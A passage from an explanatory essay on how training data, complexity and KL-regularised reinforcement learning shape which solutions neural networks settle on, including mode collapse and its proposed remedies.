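Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.01 and the accurate solution's complexity is higher by 20. With 1,000 examples, the simple solution's penalty for extra loss is 10 and the accurate solution's penalty for extra complexity is 138, so the simple solution is overwhelmingly more probable. With 100,000 examples, the penalties are 1,000 and 230, and now the accurate solution is overwhelmingly more probable. The switch happens at about 19,800 examples. The long-run behaviour of SGD showed the same trade-off between depth and width, but there it depended on the step size instead of the amount of data.

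To apply the formula to training, Carroll and colleagues treated further training like additional data. They estimated each network's complexity by measuring how much the loss rises when the weights move slightly. As expected, the specialised solution became more complex as M grew, and it became more complex than the general one at about the values of M where networks began to visit the general solution first. But the estimates stopped rising above 32 rules, perhaps because the networks had only partly memorised the rules.

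The theory also implies that networks should always reach the specialised solution eventually, yet those with 362 or more rules never left the general one. These networks may have been too small or trained too briefly, or gradient descent may follow a different principle. The simple form of the formula doesn't cover grokking either, because a network that groks moves from a complex solution to a simpler one.

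Early checks can mislead when path dependence is low. A developer who tested one of the networks with 16 to 128 rules at the right point in training would have found that it could handle new rules, but later training would have removed this ability while performance on the training data kept improving.

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to alignment. Suppose the training data describe human values so well that the intended behaviour has the lowest possible loss. A simpler rule that gets most cases right could still be more probable until there is enough data. If training stops before then, the developers get the simpler rule. Repeating the training with new seeds might not reveal the problem, because every run may end with that same rule. The paper presents this as a possibility and doesn't estimate how much data a real system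 would need.

### Reinforcement learning and narrow answers

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of answers that earn a reward. To keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, they often subtract a penalty and maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ gives the probability of each answer before this training and π the probability after it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two are. The best solution gives each answer y a probability proportional to

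π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β),

where R(y) is its reward. This is the logit rule with β as the noise, except that each answer starts with a weight equal to its earlier probability.

Training with this objective often makes a model's answers less varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that even perfect training would usually have this effect, because the model that maximises the objective usually gives less varied answers. If two answers were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, perfect training makes the higher-reward answer e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, times as likely as the other.

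When two correct methods earn the same reward, the penalty preserves the model's earlier odds between them. If the model was 15 times as likely to use the first method before training, the optimal policy keeps that 15 to 1 ratio for every β, however high the shared reward.

When two answers differ in both reward and earlier probability, β determines which becomes more likely. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, a familiar answer earns a reward of 0.75 and another earns 1, but the familiar one was about 6.7 times as likely before training. After training, the two are equally likely if β is about 0.132. At 0.15 the familiar answer is still 1.3 times as likely as the other, while at 0.01 the better one is about 11 billion times as likely. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty changes these numbers but doesn't generally restore variety. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the rewards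 of good but rare answers just enough to make all good answers equally likely. In their experiments with language models and with models that design molecules, this made the answers better and more varied.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the KL penalty prevents collapse. It proves that every answer with nonzero probability before training keeps a nonzero probability in the best solution. Both results are correct, because a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still above zero, even though no user will ever see the answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term and argues that the penalty counteracts it. It proposes dividing each reward by the answer's probability, so that rare good answers count for more.

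The same proof shows that the best solution is unique. Without a penalty, any mixture of the highest-scoring answers would be equally good, and the mixture a run ended with would depend on the path of training. With the penalty, all runs that started from the same model and fully maximised the objective would end with the same probabilities. A model can therefore give a narrow range of answers even when training has very low path dependence. Real training adjusts weights instead of setting probabilities directly, and it stops early, so runs may still differ.

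Even models from different families can come to favour the same answers during fine-tuning. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied how models respond to requests for random choices. The answers that one family favoured predicted where an unrelated family's answers would concentrate during fine-tuning. Most of this concentration happened in the first stage, when models learn from example answers. For more open-ended requests, such as a random colour name, the paper's method couldn't identify the favoured answers in advance.

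Networks that give the same answers may still work differently inside. Singh's network kept giving correct answers on its training examples while one mechanism replaced another, and the change was visible only in the tests with swapped labels. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift are just as hard to tell apart while everyone cooperates. A network can also have a settled mechanism that produces varied answers, for example if it has learned to choose at random.

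None of the experiments with seeds, fine-tuning, rival mechanisms or reinforcement learning involved parts with separate incentives. Zhao's networks and Carroll's could reach different solutions, and Singh's contained two mechanisms at once, but each network had a single loss for all its weights. The results are evidence about how often one optimiser reaches the same solution twice, not about whether several parts, each trained on its own reward, would settle into the same arrangement every time.
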